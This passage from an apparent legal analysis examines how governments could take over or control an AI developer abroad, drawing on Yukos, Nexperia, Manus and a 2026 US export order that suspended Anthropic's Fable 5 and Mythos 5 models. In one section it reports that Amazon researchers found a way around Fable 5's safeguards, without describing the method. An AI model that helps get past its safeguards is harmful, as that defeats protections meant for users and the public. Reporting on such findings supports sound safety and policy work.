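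The Dutch Supreme Court ended the dispute in 2019 (*Russian court's declaration of Yukos Oil bankruptcy not recognised in the Netherlands*). The Amsterdam appeal court had found that the Russian authorities engineered the bankruptcy by imposing illegitimate tax bills with little time to pay, denying Yukos a proper chance to defend itself and ignoring its attempts to settle. The Supreme Court agreed that recognizing the bankruptcy would violate fundamental principles of Dutch law. The liquidator had therefore never had the power to sell the shares, and Promneftstroy had never owned them.

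The European Court of Human Rights found violations in the tax proceedings against Yukos but rejected Ipek's complaints about Turkey. A government planning a takeover therefore has a practical reason to give the owners a fair hearing and a genuine appeal. The record of that hearing and appeal may be its best evidence in a foreign court several years later.

#### Claims that belong to a government

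Courts also refuse to enforce another country's criminal penalties and taxes, and many extend this to other laws by which a state exercises its public authority. In *Williams and Humbert*, Lord Mackay said the rule did not help the family because, even if the Spanish law was a penalty, Spain had finished enforcing it at home, and the companies were suing for what they said was their own property.

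A government that sues in its own name is in a weaker position. In the 1980s the British government asked Australian courts to block publication of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by a former intelligence officer who owed the government a duty of secrecy. The High Court of Australia refused in 1988 because the claim would have enforced a foreign government's interest in protecting its security service. If a researcher took the example developer's secrets to another country, the US government would probably do better to have the company sue as the owner of the secrets. A court might still treat the company's suit as a national security claim, particularly if officials had classified the model.

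#### Which government, and which board

The outcome of *Luther v Sagor* depended on a letter from the Foreign Office, and English courts still leave the choice between rival governments to ministers. In 2019 Britain recognized Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, whose re-election it considered deeply flawed. Guaidó and Maduro each appointed a board for Venezuela's central bank, and both boards claimed authority over gold held at the Bank of England.

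Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that the Supreme Court ruled in December 2021 that English courts had to accept Britain's recognition of Guaidó and could not examine whether his appointments were legal in Venezuela. A lower English court still had to decide whether to recognize the judgments of Venezuela's highest court, which had struck down the appointments. The lower court refused. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) reports that the appeal court upheld the refusal because English courts will not recognize a foreign judgment if doing so would contradict the British government's stated view.

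Venezuela's opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government before the appeal court ruled in 2023, but the dissolution did not release the gold. In August 2026, Venezuela was asking for 31 tonnes of it (Euronews, 2026, *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn*). In October, it told its foreign ministry and attorney general to press the claim (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Orders Action to Win Back Gold*). Martinez (2026) calculates in *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* that the gold was by then worth about $4 billion, roughly twice its value in the 2022 court proceedings.

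If the president appointed a new board for the example developer and an American judge suspended the appointments, two boards might give instructions to the London subsidiary, even though there is no doubt about which American government Britain recognizes. The subsidiary's bank and cloud suppliers could reasonably refuse to follow either board until a court decided between them.

### Where model weights are located

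The territorial rule works only if a court can say where the property is, a location lawyers call the situs. A server's situs is its physical location, but a developer's most valuable property is intangible and harder to locate.

The law usually treats shares as located where the company is incorporated or keeps its share register. Delaware law locates ownership of a Delaware company's shares in Delaware, so the United States can take the example developer's parent at home. Shares in the London subsidiary are in England, and an American law that claimed them directly would probably fail there. The parent would still own them, so the government should act through the parent. Paper certificates can change where shares are treated as located. In *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (OpenJurist text), the court treated King Faisal's Canadian shares as American property because only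 an American court could make the bank hand over the certificates.

A patent exists only under the law of the country that granted it. If the United States seized the developer's American patents, the company would still own its British and Norwegian patents. Trade marks work in much the same way. In 1903 France expelled the monks who made Chartreuse liqueur, and a French liquidator took their distillery and brand. The monks took the secret recipe to Spain and kept making the drink. In *Lecouturier v Rey* (1910), the House of Lords held that the monks still owned the English trade marks, because a French law could not take property in England.

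The recipe itself was a trade secret, and the law has not settled where a trade secret is located for the purposes of expropriation. A court in a secrecy case can often avoid the question by asking who promised to keep the information confidential and where that person misused it. This approach works in a claim against a researcher who signed a contract, but it does not establish which state can transfer the secret to a new owner.

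No court has decided where copied model weights are located when a state tries to seize them. The weights may not count as property apart from the drives that hold them, and copyright may not protect them. Courts could borrow at least three approaches from the law on other kinds of property.

Judges could treat each copy of the weights as being where its server is. If Congress passed a law declaring that the US government owns all of the example developer's weights, the law would then cover the copies in California but not those in London, Dublin, Norway and the UAE. This is the simplest answer, but a company that moves files between data centers every hour would also be moving its property between legal systems.

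A court could also treat the weights as located where their owner is. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), an English judge provisionally treated bitcoin as located where its owner was domiciled. Under that rule the American law might reach every copy, because the parent is a Delaware company. The comparison is imperfect because normally only one person at a time can spend a bitcoin, whereas a copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi works regardless of who holds another copy in California.

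The Iraqi case suggests asking who can compel delivery. A Norwegian court could order the cloud company to hand over a drive, which would place that copy in Norway. But if the files are encrypted and the parent holds the only key in California, an American court controls access to them. The test would then place the copy in both countries.

A government that takes over the parent company can leave most of this unresolved. The parent keeps its right to use and delete the foreign copies, whichever country they are in. The weights' legal location, or situs, becomes important if the government claims the weights directly or if a host state tries to seize the copies within its territory.

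### Insolvency law and solvent companies

Insolvency law offers a quicker route to recognition, at least for a failing company. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published a Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency in 1997, and dozens of countries have based legislation on it. Once a local court recognizes the main foreign proceeding, creditors generally cannot seize the company's local assets, and the court can let the foreign insolvency official manage them. The American version, Chapter 15 of the Bankruptcy Code, would matter if another country took over a developer with assets in the United States.

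An American takeover's effect abroad would depend on the host states' laws. Britain and two financial free zones in the UAE have adopted the Model Law, but Ireland and Norway have not.

The Model Law covers collective proceedings under a law relating to insolvency, in which a court or similar authority supervises the company's assets for reorganization or liquidation. "Collective" broadly means that the proceeding deals with the creditors as a group. A solvent developer does not need such a proceeding, and a government that takes it over to control a dangerous model is not trying to settle its debts.

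Courts disagree about whether to recognize foreign liquidations of solvent companies. In 2009 an American bankruptcy court recognized the voluntary winding-up of Betcorp, a solvent Australian company. In 2020 an English court ended its recognition of the liquidation of Sturgeon, a solvent investment fund in Bermuda. The judge held that the Model Law was for companies that were insolvent or in severe financial distress.

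A case closer to a takeover involved Global Cord Blood, a Cayman Islands company that stored umbilical cord blood in China. After allegations of fraud, a Cayman court put provisional liquidators in charge. In December 2022 a bankruptcy judge in New York refused to recognize the Cayman proceeding because its main purpose was to investigate misconduct and repair the company's management. A state that appointed an administrator to make an AI developer safer would face the same objection.

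The US government also could not easily put a healthy developer into bankruptcy to use these rules. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware dismissed the bankruptcy of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. An AI developer with heavy debts might qualify after a sudden loss of customers or funding. Its foreign subsidiaries would normally need their own proceedings.

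### Which takeovers travel best

The legal form that a government chooses at home therefore affects how much it can control abroad. The cases suggest the following order, from the most to the least likely to be effective in other countries:

1. Acquiring the parent's shares, by agreement or by compulsory purchase with compensation. A foreign court sees the same company with a new owner. *Williams and Humbert* supports this directly, and the government does not have to ask for recognition of an order against foreign property.
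2. Having a court appoint an administrator to run the parent. Courts are used to dealing with officials appointed by other courts, and they generally look to the law of the place of incorporation to see who can act for a company. But they can examine whether the proceedings were fair, as the Dutch courts did with Yukos.
3. Passing a special statute that puts the state in charge of the company. If it replaces the parent's directors, it may work almost as well as a share purchase. If it claims foreign property directly, the territorial rule stops it. A law aimed at one company also invites the charge that it is a political penalty.
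4. Issuing an executive order that neither changes the owner nor replaces the directors. The parent may obey, but the order gives the government no rights in its subsidiaries. A court at home may also strike it down, as the US Supreme Court did in 1952 when President Truman seized the steel mills.

The order of the middle two is debatable. After the Koza ruling, an English court might look less closely at a board appointed under a statute than at one appointed by a foreign judge. The administrator still ranks higher because other countries may not share the English approach, and a court process gives the owners a chance to be heard. A German court also refused to apply an Austrian statute to a failed bank's debts, which suggests that special legislation is risky, although that decision was later set aside.

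Suppose the United States bought all the shares in the example developer's parent under a law that paid the owners a fair price. The London and Dublin subsidiaries would keep the same sole shareholder, and the parent could replace their directors under local company law. The contracts for computing power in Norway and the UAE would continue with the same customer, unless they let the supplier cancel after a change of control. The government would not need a foreign court to decide who owned the weights.

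If a court-appointed administrator ran the parent instead, the London directors could ask for proof of the appointment, and perhaps for an English ruling, before following instructions. Without an allegation of corruption they would probably lose, but they could delay the handover by weeks. If a statute provided only that the United States owned the weights "wherever located", the government would have to argue in four countries about where the weights are legally located (their situs). An executive order to hand over the London copy would not bind the London directors, although the parent could pass the instruction on as shareholder.

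Under each of these forms, a host state can still use its own laws on investment, exports or national security. The Dutch government did so in 2025 with the chipmaker Nexperia, even though its Chinese parent owned it lawfully.

### Claims by foreign investors

Foreign shareholders who cannot undo a takeover may be able to claim money for it. Many investment treaties let an investor from one country take the other country's government to arbitration, usually for expropriation without adequate compensation. The arbitrators normally award damages rather than order the company's return.

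The former majority shareholders of Yukos won awards of more than $50 billion against Russia in 2014 under the Energy Charter Treaty. Russia challenged the awards in the Netherlands, where the arbitration had its legal seat. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's arguments about the arbitrators' authority but sent another issue back to a lower court (*Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos*, 2021). Russia lost there in 2024, and the Supreme Court dismissed its final appeal in October 2025 (Wilts, *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling*, 2025). Russia has not paid, so the shareholders have been pursuing its assets in other countries.

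Treaties would protect the example developer's investors unevenly. American shareholders could not use a treaty against their own government, but the US Constitution entitles them to just compensation if the government takes their property. Foreign shareholders could rely on the same right in American courts, but only some could also turn to a treaty. A Singaporean fund could try to use the trade agreement between Singapore and the United States, subject to its exception for essential security. Britain, Ireland, Norway and the United Arab Emirates have no comparable agreement with the United States.

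The same gap would affect the US government after the takeover. If Britain or the UAE seized the local copy of the weights, the American parent could not bring a treaty claim against either country. It could sue in the local courts, or the US government could raise the matter with the other government.

Disputes over treaty claims can also become disputes within the company. Koza Ltd planned to spend £3 million on an investment arbitration, and an English judge granted an injunction to stop it (*Koza Ltd and Another v Koza Altin Isletmeleri As*). A government that takes over a parent company but leaves the old management in charge of a subsidiary should therefore expect them to use the subsidiary's money against it.

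## Control through orders to the parent company or its people

An executive order gives a government no rights in a developer's foreign subsidiaries, but the government can still influence them by ordering a company or person within its jurisdiction to act. That company or person carries out the order abroad using the passwords, contracts or shareholder votes they already have. No foreign court has to recognize the order, because nobody asks a court to enforce it.

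An order to the parent company or its people works if the government can punish whoever receives it and the recipient is able to carry it out. In the early 1980s a grand jury in Florida wanted records that Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, kept at Caribbean branches, where secrecy laws protected them. The American court addressed its demand to the bank's Miami office and fined the bank $25,000 a day, more than $1.8 million in all, until it produced the records. The CLOUD Act of 2018 applies a similar rule to cloud companies. A provider under American jurisdiction that receives a valid warrant must hand over customer data it controls, even if the servers are abroad.

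### The order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon, an Anthropic investor and cloud supplier, then told the US government that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

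Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both versions, without explaining the threat. Anthropic received a formal letter at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

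Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either version to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own employees in California, unless they were US citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

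Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for every customer, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The order also took effect through cloud companies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had been offering Fable 5 from data centers in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS News' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 on AWS* (2026). On the Friday night, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). A service in Sweden had stopped within hours because of a letter from Washington, without a decision by any Swedish authority. AWS had little reason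 to refuse, since it is an American company and its parent had raised the alarm. Revoking access does not require deleting the weights, so any copies in Stockholm could presumably stay there.

This was an access order, not a takeover. The government acquired no shares, appointed no directors and did not ask for the weights. Anthropic chose how to comply, kept running the rest of its business and publicly disagreed with the decision.

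The danger was in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the researchers had found only minor flaws, and that weaker models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the administration never published its evidence.

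### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets officials notify a company that it needs a license when its product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

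Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It is private and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductor technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The regulation concerns military intelligence in a few named countries, but the license requirement also covered a hospital in Manchester.

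Export law most clearly covers the model weights. Sending them to London is an export, and giving them to a British researcher in California can also be one. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They send a question to a server and get an answer. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

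The government could argue that access to a model gives away the technology indirectly, because a rival can ask the model millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework plausible. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

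Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had held the consultation that the 2018 act requires before it controls a new technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

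Only a court could settle the legal question, and the controls ended before one could rule. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Anthropic chose to negotiate, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had applied confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier, and a long fight with the government would have been bad for the listing. An order of doubtful legality can therefore be fully effective if the company is not in a position to challenge it. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without an order.

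### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. For two weeks the order had shut out some of the people who might have helped fix the problem. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both versions. The next day Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own platforms and promised that the cloud companies would follow as soon as possible.

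In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also offered officials earlier access to important new models and a share of its computing power for testing.

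Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no hearing or appeal. The government gained some influence over Anthropic's future releases without owning any part of the company. It had less influence than a takeover would have given it, but none of an owner's duties.

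#### What allied governments could do

France's minister for Europe, Benjamin Haddad, responded to the order by saying that Europe could not remain a market dependent on technology controlled elsewhere (Rennolds 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Four days after the order, France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from Mistral, a French developer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the ban showed the danger of relying too heavily on certain models, and officials in London and Brussels also voiced concern (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

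These plans were all for the next crisis. No ally had a legal means of turning Fable 5 back on, because none controlled a copy it could run. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. It argues that Americans lost the model too, and that export law was probably the most readily available tool. That seems right about the motive, but a British company that depended on Fable 5 still lost access to it.

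### Meta and Manus

Two months later, a Chinese order had an effect abroad by a different route. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed it, and the business moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). Chinese authorities began investigating almost immediately, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to undo the sale on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the purchase was legal.

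China had no authority over Meta's headquarters in California or Manus's in Singapore, but it could restrict the people who had built the product. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China during the review. Singapore does not appear to have ordered the separation or publicly tried to prevent it. Meta had its own reason to comply, because Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising on its social networks, even though the networks are not available in China.

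Undoing the purchase took months. In early June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). By mid-June it had cut all operational and data-sharing ties, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again. Some users would lose data they had generated since 29 December, around the date of the purchase. Manus attributed this loss to rules in "specific jurisdictions" (AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026)).

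China also stopped short of taking Manus over. It reversed a private sale, and the company kept its base in Singapore. The case still matters for a takeover because it shows that a state can force a foreign company to change owners by pressuring a few individuals. The founders of the example developer could avoid this pressure only by keeping themselves, and anything else they would hate to lose, out of the home state's reach. The reversal was also incomplete, because Meta could return the company and close the shared accounts, but its engineers still knew what they had seen in about five months of working with Manus.

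### Local courts that overrode American orders

Neither Anthropic's customers nor Manus's asked a foreign court to preserve the old arrangement, but customers and directors in two older disputes did so and won.

Fruehauf-France made truck trailers. Its American parent, Fruehauf Corporation, owned two-thirds of the shares and chose five of the eight directors. In late 1964 the French company agreed to supply 60 trailers to the truck maker Berliet, which planned to send them on to China. The United States banned such trade at the time, and in January 1965 the US Treasury ordered the parent to stop the sale. The parent passed the order on to Fruehauf-France. Berliet refused to cancel and threatened to claim more than five million francs in damages.

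The three French directors sued the American directors. In February a commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and complete the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May. The judges thought that breaking the contract could ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. In their view, the directors should have served the company's interests rather than obeyed its majority shareholder. The US Treasury then dropped the matter, because the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary and could not be blamed for the delivery.

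The host state answered an order to the parent with something close to a takeover of the subsidiary. The parent kept all its shares, but its five votes on the board had no effect while the administrator was in charge.

The Dutch case arose from the Siberian gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law, the United States restricted the sale of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in June 1982 it extended the restrictions to American-owned companies abroad. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose ultimate parent was in Texas, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect ground vibrations. The geophones were to go to the Soviet Union. In July Sensor told the buyer that the American rules prevented it from delivering.

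The buyer sued in The Hague and won on 17 September. Dutch law governed the contract, and the judge considered whether international law allowed the United States to regulate the sale. A state may regulate its own nationals, but Sensor was a Dutch company regardless of who owned it. A state may sometimes also regulate conduct abroad that directly harms it at home, but shipping geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union did not directly harm the United States. The judge ordered Sensor to deliver or pay 5,000 guilders for each day of delay. President Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions that November, after weeks of protest from European governments.

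Both decisions are old and dealt with commercial goods, and the one in The Hague was an urgent interim ruling. A court might be less willing to enforce a contract if the home state said the product could help someone build a weapon, especially if the host state's experts agreed.

A host court would also have difficulty giving an AI developer's customers the delivery that Berliet got. Fruehauf-France could make the trailers and Sensor could ship the geophones, so an order to deliver was enough. If the example developer's parent cut off its Dublin subsidiary, an Irish judge could award the customers damages, but an administrator could not restore the service without a working copy of the weights.

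Speed is also a problem. The French court took several weeks to appoint its administrator, and the Dutch buyer got its judgment about seven weeks after Sensor refused to deliver. Anthropic, by contrast, needed less than five hours on 12 June. A court can act within a day in an emergency, but someone has to hear about the order before the parent carries it out.

### The EU blocking statute

The European Union has tried to give its companies a general defense against such orders. In 1996 the United States passed laws that punished foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The EU responded the same year with Regulation 2271/96, usually called the blocking statute. It forbids companies incorporated in the EU to comply with certain foreign laws, directly or through a subsidiary or other intermediary. It therefore covers an Irish subsidiary of an American company but generally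 not an American company's branch in Dublin.

European courts and authorities may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws. A company that suffers losses because of the laws can sue whoever caused them and recover damages from that party's assets in the EU. If obeying the blocking statute would seriously harm the company's interests or the EU's, the European Commission can allow the company to comply with the foreign law.

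The blocking statute applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which are American sanctions laws on Cuba and Iran. The list does not include the Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick used against Anthropic, so an Irish or French company could follow his order without breaking the statute. The Commission can add laws to the list unless the European Parliament or the member states veto the change. It did so in 2018, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the change took two months.

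Even for listed laws, the protection is partial. The German telephone company Telekom Deutschland, whose group made about half its turnover in the United States, cancelled its contracts with the Hamburg branch of Iran's Bank Melli after the American sanctions returned in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may not cancel a contract in order to comply with the listed sanctions. If the evidence suggests that motive, the company must prove it had another. But the court told the German judges to consider whether keeping the contract would expose Telekom Deutschland to disproportionate losses. Many large European companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they feared American penalties more than European ones.

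Britain's powers are more flexible because they aren't limited to a list of foreign laws. Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, ministers can forbid people doing business in the UK to comply with a foreign trade measure that threatens British trading interests. In August 1982 they used the act to order four companies to disregard the American pipeline restrictions. If the US government told the example developer's parent to close the London office, ministers could direct the London company not to cooperate. The company would then have to disobey either the ministers or its parent, and the parent might have to explain to the US government why the order hadn't been carried out.

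### Which assets an order reaches

Suppose the US government orders the example developer to shut down its main model everywhere outside the United States. The parent can use its remote controls over the Norwegian and Emirati servers and close the accounts of foreign users. It can also ask its cloud suppliers to revoke access, and those with American parents will probably comply as fast as AWS did. None of this depends on who owns the servers or where a court would say the weights are.

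The order is weaker against a supplier that has no American parent. The British cloud company in Norway is outside the Commerce Department's direct authority unless American export rules cover something it holds. They might, because those rules can still apply when American technology passes from one foreign owner to another. A company that wants more Nvidia chips would also think carefully before refusing. But if Norway ordered it to preserve its copy of the weights, it would probably obey Norway.

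A similar limit applies to copies in London and Dublin. The parent could delete them remotely before anyone objected. If a local director had already taken a copy offline, the parent would have to use its votes to replace the director, and by then a court might have appointed an administrator, as in the Fruehauf case. No order to the parent would affect a stolen copy.

The home state can put pressure on people who live there, hold its citizenship or have something there to lose. The United States can cut off a British researcher's access to the model and threaten prosecution if the researcher shares the weights. China apparently achieved more in the Manus case because the founders were in the country, but neither government could make anyone do useful work.

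Orders to the parent company therefore work much better for stopping a service than for running one. An American government that wanted to use the Norwegian and Emirati sites itself would still need foreign help every day. If it instead ordered the parent to delete the foreign copies, it would depend on the parent for evidence that they were gone, having just threatened it with prosecution.

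## When another country resists: the Nexperia dispute

An order to a parent company loses its force when managers abroad stop obeying the parent and their own government protects them. This happened in October 2025 at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government intervened. It is the best-documented recent case of a state intervention splitting a technology company, although much of the evidence comes from the two sides' own statements.

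Nexperia grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips and is based in Nijmegen. It ships more than 110 billion parts a year, most of them simple chips for cars and electronics. Wingtech Technology, a company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech holds the shares through Yuching, a Hong Kong company. Nexperia's Dutch companies own subsidiaries in China, including factories.

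Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, packaged them and tested them. Neither the European factories nor the Asian plants could produce finished chips without the other.

### The minister's order

In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist. Suppliers then needed a license to send it American technology, and officials would normally refuse one. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, remained Nexperia's chief executive (court papers quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June*, 2025). On 30 September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one, including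 Nexperia.

On the same day, Vincent Karremans, the Dutch economics minister, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. The 1952 law lets ministers secure essential goods ahead of an emergency, for example by ordering a company to keep them where they are. The law firm Loyens & Loeff says no Dutch government had used it before. For up to a year, the order required Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide to get the minister's permission before changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff.

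Karremans gave his reasons in a letter to parliament dated 14 October (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to another company Zhang owned. He also wrote that he had acted without instructions from any other country. The law firm Orrick nevertheless concludes in *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) that the order appears to have stemmed from the American restrictions. It bases this on the government's statement to the court that it had been preparing the order before the new American rule came out.

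In a second letter, in November, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken said that the order was not a takeover and only made the state a supervisor that could block harmful decisions. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, pointed out that the act does not specify such powers or set criteria for using them. A veto this broad comes close to directing a company's decisions, but the minister did not choose the company's managers.

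### The court's measures

The managers changed because of a separate case. On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies, to investigate how Zhang was running the business. The chamber suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote. It also transferred all but one of Yuching's shares to an administrator.

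The court's own account, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, explains that Yuching still owns the shares and has temporarily lost its majority of the votes, so this was not an expropriation. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court that November, complaining that the chamber had made its first rulings in a single day without hearing Wingtech's side (Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*).

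The chamber says the minister's order played no part in its decision, and the two measures are legally separate. In practice they were less separate, because the Dutch state joined the court case to explain its order, and the minister later cited the court's measures as a reason he could safely suspend the order.

### From an export block to a separate company

China responded to the order on 4 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch public learned of it, by requiring licenses for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The licensing process was slow and uncertain, and some customers had to stop production for lack of chips. Malaysia and the Philippines imposed no such requirement, and Nexperia's plants there continued to deliver.

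Wingtech demanded Zhang's reinstatement as part of any deal to restart exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025). Zhang was not reinstated. On 1 November the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, and the United States then suspended its new ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, once China appeared to be granting permits. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

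Some early news reports said that the Netherlands had handed Nexperia back. Calatayud and Kirby's *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (2025) was one of them, and Dow Jones had to correct it because the court's measures were still in force. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member of the Volt party asked whether the minister's order would have been enough without the court. It probably would not have been. The minister could suspend his own order as a concession to China, but not the court's measures, which still kept Wingtech out after he had done so.

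Exports resumed, but the company remained divided. The Chinese subsidiary had declared itself operationally independent. Nexperia (2026) accuses the Chinese managers of ignoring head office, refusing wafers offered on commercial terms, withholding payments, opening unauthorized bank accounts and misappropriating the company's seals. In China, a company's official seal can make a document binding much as a signature does elsewhere, so whoever holds it can often act for the company even if the shareholder objects. The Dutch side stopped shipping wafers, citing unpaid bills.

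The Chinese business then replaced what it had lost. By March 2026 it had begun making chips from 12-inch wafers without the European factories (Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026)). That month its employees' accounts on the group's computer systems were blocked. By the end of August it had a new system for running the business, held all the data itself and had reconnected its major customers electronically, according to a Wingtech filing described in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

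### The lawsuit in Dongguan

On 22 May 2026 Wingtech announced that a court in Dongguan, in southern China, had accepted its lawsuit against three Dutch companies in the Nexperia group and three of their executives. Wingtech and Yuching want 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, in damages. They also want the defendants to get the minister's order revoked and the Amsterdam proceedings ended. The defendants cannot revoke a Dutch minister's order, but the plaintiffs demand as a fallback that they give Wingtech all the shares in the main Dutch operating company and its subsidiaries without payment.

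The suit relies on China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which took effect in June 2021. The law forbids any person or organization from carrying out, or helping to carry out, a foreign state's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or organizations. Anyone harmed this way can ask a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop. Unlike the EU blocking statute, the law is not limited to a list of specific foreign laws. Wingtech argues that the minister's order and the Amsterdam court's measures were discriminatory, and that Nexperia's executives helped to enforce them.

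China's March 2025 rules implementing its anti-foreign sanctions law encourage private lawsuits. They also let officials restrict exports, data transfers and work permits, according to Mondaq's *China further formalizes its anti-foreign sanctions legal arsenal*.

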